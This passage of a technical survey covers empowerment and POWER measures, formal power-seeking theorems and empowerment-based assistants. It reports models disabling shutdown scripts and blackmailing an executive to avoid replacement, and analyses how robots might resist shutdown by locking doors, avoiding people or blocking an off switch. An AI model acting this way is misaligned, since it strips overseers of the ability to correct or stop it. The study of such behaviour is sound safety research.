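where J is the reward per step from the best skill, averaged over reward functions, and I is the information that the skills convey about the future state, in natural logarithms. If the skills achieve the maximum, I is the agent's empowerment. J is closely related to POWER. If the skills include the best policy for every reward function, J is exactly γ times the POWER of the state for these rewards. The theorem therefore guarantees an empowered agent a minimum of POWER.

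The guaranteed minimum can be far below the true value. Suppose a world has four states, the agent can go straight to any of them and stay there, and γ is close to 1. Its empowerment is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so the theorem guarantees a J of about 0.69. The true value is about 2.06. With 16 states, the guarantee is about 1.4 and the true value is about 7.1.

A guaranteed minimum also doesn't mean that the more empowered of two states is better for later tasks. Ji and colleagues describe one state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two others, and a second from which it can aim for any of three but may land in the wrong one. Suppose the agent never misses from the first state, while from the second it hits its target 80% of the time and lands in each of the other two states 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But the second has slightly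 more POWER, 0.675 against 0.667, if rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and all the destinations are terminal.

The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds. A machinist who can set a cutter to any of a million positions within one millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes smoothly with position, all million settings are worth nearly the same. The guarantee also fails if the reward distribution favours particular states. The agent may then have a lot of control over things that no likely task involves, which is a mathematical version of Sen's objection.

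### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues approach the connection from a measure of power that begins with goals. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham had proposed it as a way to measure how much power people have when an AI system acts alongside them. For each of N candidate goals, the capability C(g) is the probability that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it, optionally with a discount for delay. The person's individual power is

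log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the goals and a higher exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. A person who can certainly attain any of four goals has 2 bits.

When ζ = 1, individual power is a form of POWER. Suppose each goal is a terminal state, and each reward function gives 1 for reaching one of the goals and 0 otherwise. If the person pursues each goal optimally and has enough time, POWER approaches the average of the capabilities as γ approaches 1. Individual power is then log₂(N × POWER).

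Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to path ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is how much an observer learns about the person's goal from the resulting path, measured as the mutual information between the two. An observer who guesses the goal from the outcome is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality turns this success rate into a lower bound on goal revelation. If the person has one of two equally likely goals and attains it nine times in ten, the bound is 0.53 bits. The goal can influence the path only through the person's actions, so goal revelation can't exceed the information those actions convey. Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could convey, so goal revelation can't exceed empowerment.

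None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two control panels for a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first lets the person flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but the switches affect no goal. It gives 8³, or 512, paths and 9 bits of empowerment, although every capability is 0. The second lets the person choose one of the four goals and reach it with certainty at any of the three steps, or do nothing. It gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

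POWER can rank the panels wrongly in the same way. If each state's reward is drawn independently from 0 to 1, the first panel has a long-run POWER of about 0.99, because the person can set the switches in any of 128 ways and leave them there. The second panel has a POWER of about 0.83. The ranking reverses only if the reward distribution concentrates on the four goals.

Revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a panel with two goals delivers the chosen one nine times in ten and otherwise fails the same way for both. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires so that each choice delivers the other goal, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but both capabilities drop to 0. POWER would not drop, because it is calculated as if the person would discover the swap and press the other button. Capability is calculated from a model of what the person would actually do, much like Turner's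 correction for agents that don't find their best options.

The researchers simulated 1,000 random environments to see how closely the measures agree in ordinary cases. Each environment had 50 states, and a person in it had eight actions, five possible outcomes and one step to act. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no irrelevant switches. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the same state had the highest revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%.

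The chain requires a fixed number of steps, a world that everyone can observe in full, and one goal at a time. The floor also requires that all goals be equally likely beforehand and that no path satisfy two of them, although the researchers derive another floor for overlapping goals. If the model of the person's behaviour is wrong, the floor may not hold for the real person. The numbers also depend on the list of goals. Adding a goal that uses the seven switches would give the first panel some individual power, but its empowerment would still be 9 bits.

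## What the power-seeking theorems show about survival and open options

An empowerment maximizer seeks control because its designer made control its goal. Most agents have other goals, such as delivering parcels or winning a game, but control may help them too. The cleaning robot has a reason to keep its battery charged because it can't clean without power. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have such reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some means serve a wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

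Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both claims are true, we can predict something about how a future AI system will behave without knowing its final goal. Several theorems about power-seeking are attempts to formalize this argument.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues), the 2021 version of the paper that introduced POWER, considers agents that pursue their reward functions perfectly. It compares how many reward functions favour each choice, rather than assuming a particular reward function.

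Suppose a robot has to settle for good in one of three states: switched off, in the workshop or in the garden. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it chooses the state with the highest reward. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | Workshop | Garden | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Workshop |
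| 1 | 3 | 2 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Garden |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Garden |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. The same is true for any three different reward values, so if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, staying on is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. If the robot could settle in 99 states besides the off state, the share would be 99%.

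A permutation rearranges the rewards among the states, and all the rearrangements of one reward function form its orbit. When Turner and colleagues write that most reward functions favour one choice over another, they mean that in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. It is also only a count, and does not measure how often designers or training would produce each reward function.

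In larger worlds one can't list every case, so the proof uses a swap. Suppose the robot is at a fork where the left corridor leads only to a shed and the right corridor leads to the workshop or the garden. Without the garden, the two sides have the same layout, so the right side contains a copy of the left. For any reward function that makes going left strictly better, we can exchange the rewards of the two corridors, and those of the shed and the workshop. The robot can then gain on the right everything it could gain on the left before. Having the garden as well can't reduce that, so going right is now strictly better. Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so two different functions never turn into the same one. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and those that favour left can't be a majority in any orbit.

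The argument for POWER is similar. POWER averages over a distribution of reward functions, so Turner and colleagues apply the swap to every function in the distribution at once. For most rearrangements of any distribution, a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that other state. The result doesn't cover every rearrangement because a distribution can favour any state. For example, if it always gives being off a reward of 1 and everything else 0, being off has the highest possible POWER. If the rewards for all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the swap leaves the distribution of reward functions unchanged, and the result always holds.

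Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single terminal state. For an agent that maximizes long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under most reward functions if the agent could settle in at least two other states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

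Seeking POWER is not always optimal, however. In one small world that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't require them to. It only requires that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's decisions. A decision procedure is retargetable from death to survival if every setting that makes it choose death can be rearranged into one that makes it choose survival. If each setting that leads to death has n such rearrangements, and none of them overlap, at least n times as many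 settings lead to survival as to death. A Pac-Man that can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple has two such rearrangements, so again at least two thirds of the settings lead to survival. The result also covers some agents that learn by trial and error, but not an agent that chooses death whatever its settings are.

Whether most reward functions favour survival depends on what they score. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except "down" is fatal. If the reward function scores final outcomes, most reward functions favour going down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If it scores the first action itself, four out of five reward functions favour a fatal action.

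Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for keys and swords cannot send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords become more valuable than keys. By this reasoning, avoiding shutdown could become more common as agents become capable of it.

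But developers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The goal must be compatible with training, meaning that the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible for that goal. Several goals may meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

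Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not test the agent's goal in these new states, so rearranging their rewards gives another goal compatible with training. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose being off is worth 5 and each step in a garden is worth 1. With γ at 0.75, staying in the garden forever is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, each step in the garden is worth 5 and staying forever is worth 20, while being off is worth 1, so the agent carries on. If there are n states like the garden, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least nine tenths when there are nine such states.

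The proof assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, that it gives enough weight to later rewards, and that no reward is negative. The last condition matters because an agent that is penalized for every step it stays on may get more total reward by shutting down, like the hungry agent in the earlier example of homeostatic rewards.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected people to penalize misbehaviour, so it would earn high reward and keep its goal. But training might instead favour goals that make an agent accept shutdown, and the theorem doesn't show which effect is stronger.

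### From useful means to actual behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results support the fear that motivates them, that AI systems will take power from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that some means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents will probably pursue those means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To justify the fear, one would have to show that agents will probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

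The theorems partly bridge the first gap. A reward function can include everything an agent cares about, such as an objection to robbing banks, so an optimal policy already accounts for the costs of staying on as well as the benefits. The theorems therefore describe what an ideal agent with a given reward function would do, but not which reward functions real agents will have or how much power those agents will seek.

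Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He calls permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a capable AI system with reasonably good training might reliably learn that shutting down is better than harming people.

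He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. Suppose that instead of switching off, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which it counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the agent can settle in any of 98 Dreamland states or in one of two rooms outside it, then 98% of reward functions favour Dreamland when rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the dreams as much the same, counting states is a poor guide, which also undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown.

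A defender could reply that we should count only outcomes that the agent's goal treats differently. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards depend only on which items the player has collected. If an agent doesn't care what it dreams about, all of Dreamland then counts as one outcome. This answers the puzzle well, but it requires some knowledge of what the agent cares about.

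The best reply to Thorstad's optimism about training is that understanding human values is different from sharing them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that an intelligent system may know what people want, but argues that it won't act on that knowledge unless its goals are aligned with theirs. As part of his evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up research. This answer shows the kind of moral understanding Turner accepts a system may have, but it is weak evidence about what an agent trained to cure cancer would do.

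Another objection is that people seek power because evolution made them that way, and AI systems will not share that history. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on AI systems resembling people. He does take one version of the objection seriously, which is that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways if developers make an effort to do so, an effort that was absent from human evolution.

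### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random, and asks how it would behave. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who may care about any detail of the world, including her own actions. If Sia has to make a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. She therefore has no bias towards survival when she chooses between shutting down and carrying on, provided she has no decisions to make afterwards.

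When one act leads to further choices, a bias toward that act appears. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine later prizes. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so the probability that she waits is nine in ten. The robot with three places to settle is in a similar position, since staying switched on leaves it with another choice.

But a bias towards more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. In the first round, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices.

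An empowerment maximizer can make the same mistake. If it looks only one step ahead and the safe option leaves it no further choices, it keeps playing until it dies. The agent on the bridge made a similar mistake when it moved to the windy edge to reach the bells.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology. Critics have replied that even if every plan is equally likely to be best, there is a bias towards first steps that many plans share. For example, if nine out of ten plans begin with building a tool, the best plan probably does too. Gallow agrees, but he points to a bias in the other direction. Plans with uncertain results average over good and bad outcomes, so they are less likely to be best. He does not know which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

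He does find some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one, so she keeps them two times in three if her desires for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. But an empowerment maximizer may have no reason to protect its own control program. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that even agents with ordinary goals aren't irrational if they fail to preserve those goals.

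Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about power. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Tarsney thinks survival usually offers this advantage, because a living agent can often get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. An exception is a worker honeybee defending its hive against a mammal. It usually dies if it stings, but it can't defend the hive by staying alive and doing nothing.

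Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the veto, which always avoids the disliked outcome, while the boost avoids it five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

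The veto gives 0.42 bits of empowerment and the boost gives 0.21, so an empowerment maximizer chooses the veto. POWER is 0.6 for both when rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Tarsney uses choices of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents with random goals are more likely to choose, without knowing more about how their goals arise. So neither empowerment nor POWER can predict in general what agents will want.

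Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects a very good outcome or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the thesis may predict little. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals. His view here is close to that of Thorstad and Gallow, who both think that stronger predictions require evidence about how training shapes what agents want.

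### Control and survival as means

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues proposed that agents should seek control when they have nothing more specific to do. The theorems support part of this proposal. They describe an agent that knows its goal and an observer who does not, but the same calculation applies to an agent that has yet to learn its goal.

Suppose the robot will find out tomorrow how much reward it gets for being off, for being in the workshop and for being in the garden. Its expected reward, like POWER, rises with the number of states it keeps open, so today it has a reason to keep its options open. Tomorrow it can go to the best state and give up the others without losing any reward, and if the best state is off, it will switch itself off. An empowerment maximizer never reaches a point where it can give up options without loss, because it has no goal that determines how much control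 is enough.

Turner's method of attainable utility preservation uses a related idea to make agents more cautious. It rewards an agent for doing its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve various other goals. If a factory robot has a faulty reward function, for example, the penalty discourages it from breaking expensive equipment before its designers can correct the fault. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious behaviour even when the other goals were randomly generated. But because the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, the method, unlike empowerment maximization, also discourages an agent from gaining power.

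The theorems likewise support survival only as a means to a goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It needs to keep going until the milk arrives and has no reason to continue after that. It also has no reason to object if its owner scraps it and gives the job to a faster robot. A replacement would not satisfy the concern that Jonas attributes to organisms.

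Tests of trained language models have found behaviour that looks like self-preservation, but its cause is unclear. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. Some models disabled the script, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. They may have resisted only to finish the task, with survival as a means to that end. When researchers at Google DeepMind made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting. In another experiment that year, Anthropic had models play a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced. Many tried to blackmail the executive responsible, and some did so even when the new model shared their goals. Instrumental convergence does not easily explain this last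 result, because the replacement would have pursued those goals anyway. The models may have cared about their own survival, or they may have been imitating human writing, in which characters usually try to stay alive.

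## What an empowerment maximizer does to other agents

People will sometimes want to switch off an empowerment maximizer. Guckelsberger and Salge inferred that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent this, because its actions have no effect while it is off. Whether the inference holds depends on what the robot can predict and how far ahead it looks.

### When a robot would resist shutdown

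Suppose the agent on the line is a robot that senses only its position. With a horizon of ten steps, it can reach 21 positions, so its empowerment is 4.39 bits. If a technician is going to switch it off in two steps, it can reach only five positions, which gives 2.32 bits. Keeping the technician out, for example by locking the door, therefore raises its score. But if the technician is 20 steps away, the robot scores 4.39 bits whether or not the door is locked, so it has no reason to lock it yet. A short horizon therefore delays resistance, perhaps until it is too late to succeed.

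For the robot to have a reason to resist shutdown, its model must also include what the switch does. A robot that doesn't know this expects 4.39 bits of empowerment whatever the technician does. A robot also has no reason to resist if it expects to be shut down regardless of its actions.

The robot's motive to stay on is weaker if it expects to be on again soon. If it will be off for the next three steps and then resume, it can use the remaining seven to reach 15 positions, or 3.91 bits. Staying on is still better, but only by about half a bit. If the technician also fits a motor that lets it move up to two cells per step, it can reach 29 positions, or 4.86 bits, so it has a reason to let the technician in. If the robot counts only the steps during which it is running, a night switched off counts as zero steps and doesn't reduce its empowerment.

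An empowerment maximizer can resist being stopped by keeping away from people. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot with a common safety feature that stops it when a person comes too close. Inside that distance the robot's empowerment was zero, and it was also lower just outside, because the person might step towards it. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore avoid people. When Salge and Polani gave the robot a better prediction of where the person was heading, it could keep more empowerment nearby, provided it stayed behind them.

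### Noise, rivals and movable objects

The formula for empowerment treats other agents as part of the environment, like walls and weather. They matter only through their effect on what the agent can do and sense.

An unpredictable agent acts as noise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, tested this with two simulated discs that bounced off each other on a flat surface. At each step a disc could turn by up to 45 degrees before accelerating. They calculated the four-step empowerment of one disc from many starting points, using 625 sequences of turns and simulating each ten times. The other disc turned at random, moved in a straight line or stayed fixed. Empowerment was substantially lower when the first disc collided with the random disc than in the other two cases, so an empowerment maximizer would steer around the random disc without any rule against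 collisions. However, some starting points where the discs already overlapped had high empowerment, because the discs pushed each other apart and the extra speed let the first disc reach more places.

Other agents can also be rivals. The agents in the 2014 study competed for a shared food supply, but agents can also compete for control itself. Salge and Polani point out that if one agent fully controls a shared variable, such as a robot's position, the other has no control over it.

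A predictable agent can instead serve as a movable object. If a robot senses where people are, a person who always steps aside would raise its empowerment, just as the pushable box raised that of the agent on the grid. The robot would then have a reason to stay close to the person and herd them, and its drive would not distinguish the person from the box.

### Groups of empowerment maximizers

When every agent maximizes empowerment, each one's control depends on what the rest might do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the other agents' actions as noise. An algorithm works out how each agent should vary its actions to convey the most information, given how the others vary theirs, and repeats this until no agent can convey more by changing.

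The researchers first linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent turned its own pendulum at the hinge and sensed only its own angle, with a horizon of 1.3 seconds. A pendulum counted as upright if it was within about 57 degrees of vertical, which is a loose standard. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left one got upright at many strengths where it would otherwise have failed.

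The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without empowerment maximization, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell as individuals lost control of their headings. When each agent steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, all the agents except the leader maximized the leader's empowerment. These followers gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's by lining up with each other, and the leader travelled in the opposite direction.

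These patterns depend on the choice of sensor. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents kept open as many different future views as possible and formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. The two models differ in other ways too, so the sensor may not explain the whole contrast. The 2026 agents also choose each action as if all the others will do nothing, so they cannot plan around one another's moves.

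### Adding another agent's empowerment

Coupled empowerment maximization gives an agent a stake in somebody else's control. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it for a computer-controlled companion in a video game. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

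Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another's sensors, here from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Maximizing it keeps the companion where it can affect the player. A negative weight on the player's empowerment would make the companion an enemy that tries to reduce the player's control. Van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, credit the method with both supportive and antagonistic behaviour, but the companion experiments tested only support.

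The game was a simple dungeon in which the player, the companion and their enemies took turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion looked two actions ahead. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy as long as the player's empowerment had any positive weight. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if only its own empowerment had counted, and it stood diagonally to the player to avoid blocking the way.

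One of the two failures that required changes was that the companion ignored any injury that would not kill the player within the number of steps it looked ahead. This happened because a player in this game can act at full strength until their health reaches zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model so that an action's chance of working falls in proportion to the player's health, which makes the player vulnerable in the way real bodies are. The companion then protected the player from smaller injuries as well.

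The companion also tended to flee from the player, because its calculation treated every player action as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers corrected this with "trust", which excludes any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. A similar correction could stop a robot from avoiding people who can switch it off, but only by making it plan as if they never would.

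When enemies threatened both of them, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a non-fatal hit, then killed the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. This behaviour matches the priorities the researchers wanted, but they had found the weights by trial and error. They judged the behaviour by watching a few scenarios, and no human players took part.

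### Replacing Asimov's three laws

In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Robots can't reliably interpret words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani propose replacing each law with a quantity to maximize. They present these quantities as rough guides to safe behaviour, not a complete ethics.

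For the first law, the robot maximizes the human's empowerment, measured from the human's actions to the human's sensors. In one simulation, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a human's way. The human's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, but only if the human was close enough to walk through the gap this created. The human's empowerment fell when the robot stood right beside them, blocking their movement.

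The translation misses harm that leaves control intact, such as pain that soon passes. It can also rule out protective measures. A gate at the top of the stairs reduces a toddler's empowerment, because the formula counts a fall as one more outcome the toddler can bring about. The gate raises empowerment only if the robot's model includes accidental falls and they would remove enough of the toddler's options within the horizon. Salge and Polani point to laws that restrict people now to prevent environmental damage later. A robot would need a far longer horizon to account for that benefit, and it would also have to recognize humans and know what they can sense and do.

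Obedience is modeled as transfer empowerment from the human to the robot. To keep this high, the robot stays where the human can affect it and responds consistently to the human's actions, so that the human can learn to direct it with gestures. In a simulation where the robot copied a person's movements whenever it could see the person, transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view of them.

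But a robot can respond consistently to commands without obeying them. One that always stops when told to go and goes when told to stop has as much transfer empowerment as one that does what it is told. Salge and Polani also think a proper treatment needs closed-loop empowerment, so that the robot and the human can react to each other within the horizon.

The robot's own empowerment replaces the third law, and this brings back the problem of shutdown. In the simulation with the safety feature, transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around the person, where the robot's own empowerment began to fall. The person gained control of the robot's position there and the robot lost it. Maximizing transfer empowerment therefore draws the robot towards people who can stop it, while maximizing its own empowerment drives it away from them.

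Asimov settled such conflicts by ranking his laws. Salge and Polani think that under a strict ranking, only human empowerment would affect the robot's choices, since almost any action changes it slightly. A weighted sum avoids this, but somebody has to choose the weights. They suggest that with a long enough horizon, maximizing human empowerment alone might produce the other two drives, because a working, responsive robot gives people more options.

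That would not guarantee that the robot accepts shutdown. Suppose a person can bring about four results while a helpful robot is on, one of which is switching it off, but only two once it is off. Their one-step empowerment is 2 bits with the robot on and 1 bit with it off. Disabling the switch would leave three results, or 1.58 bits, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. But it also has a reason to block the person's hand when they reach for the switch, because shutdown would reduce their empowerment from 2 bits to 1.

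### Assistants that empower their users

Researchers have since tried human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants. It is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to a language model that helps people write code. The method takes code written by people and finds the longest continuation whose probability under another language model stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that predictable part and leave the rest to the user. For example, if each next word has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes six words and stops, because the probability of seven is only 0.48.

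The reasoning is that predictable text gives the programmer little empowerment, so typing it wastes their effort, while design decisions can lead to many different programs. But a predictable choice can still matter. A default security setting is easy to predict, and the rare user who needs a different one may not notice that the assistant has filled it in.

An assistant can also serve its user at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant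 that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

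The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal or built a bottleneck and stood in it. One left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants that pursued the user's goal often froze a bystander who came near the user. Those maximizing empowerment did so less often, which Yang and colleagues suspect is because these assistants already expected the bystander to move at random.

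The percentages count any loss, however small, and compare it with a random assistant rather than no assistant. The estimate of empowerment covers only an agent's first move, after which everyone moves at random for two steps. It can detect a blocked path, but it largely leaves out what the trained assistant would do next.

To address this, the researchers had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, much as the game companion combined its own with the player's. They tested this on 110 more layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the theory doesn't determine how much weight a bystander deserves.

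Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer to the question of weights. They reject channel capacity because it ignores whether people can attain goals, an objection that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate with the panel of useless switches. Instead they start from individual power, the measure based on a person's chances of attaining many possible goals, and combine the values for everyone affected:

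P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's power, the sum runs over all the people, and a higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 and 5 bits have a combined power of 0.91. Giving the weaker person one more bit raises it to 1.83, but no increase for the stronger person can raise it above 1. An assistant with this objective would therefore have little reason to help a powerful user at a weak bystander's expense.

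Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI system that favours actions that keep this quantity high over time would follow orders, accept correction and protect people and itself from harm. They argue from axioms and stylized situations, and leave experiments to a later paper. The measure accounts for the system's own behaviour, so if a robot always blocked its off switch, a person's chance of attaining the goal of having it switched off would be zero. But that is one goal among many, and blocking the switch might still score higher if people could attain far fewer of the others without the robot.
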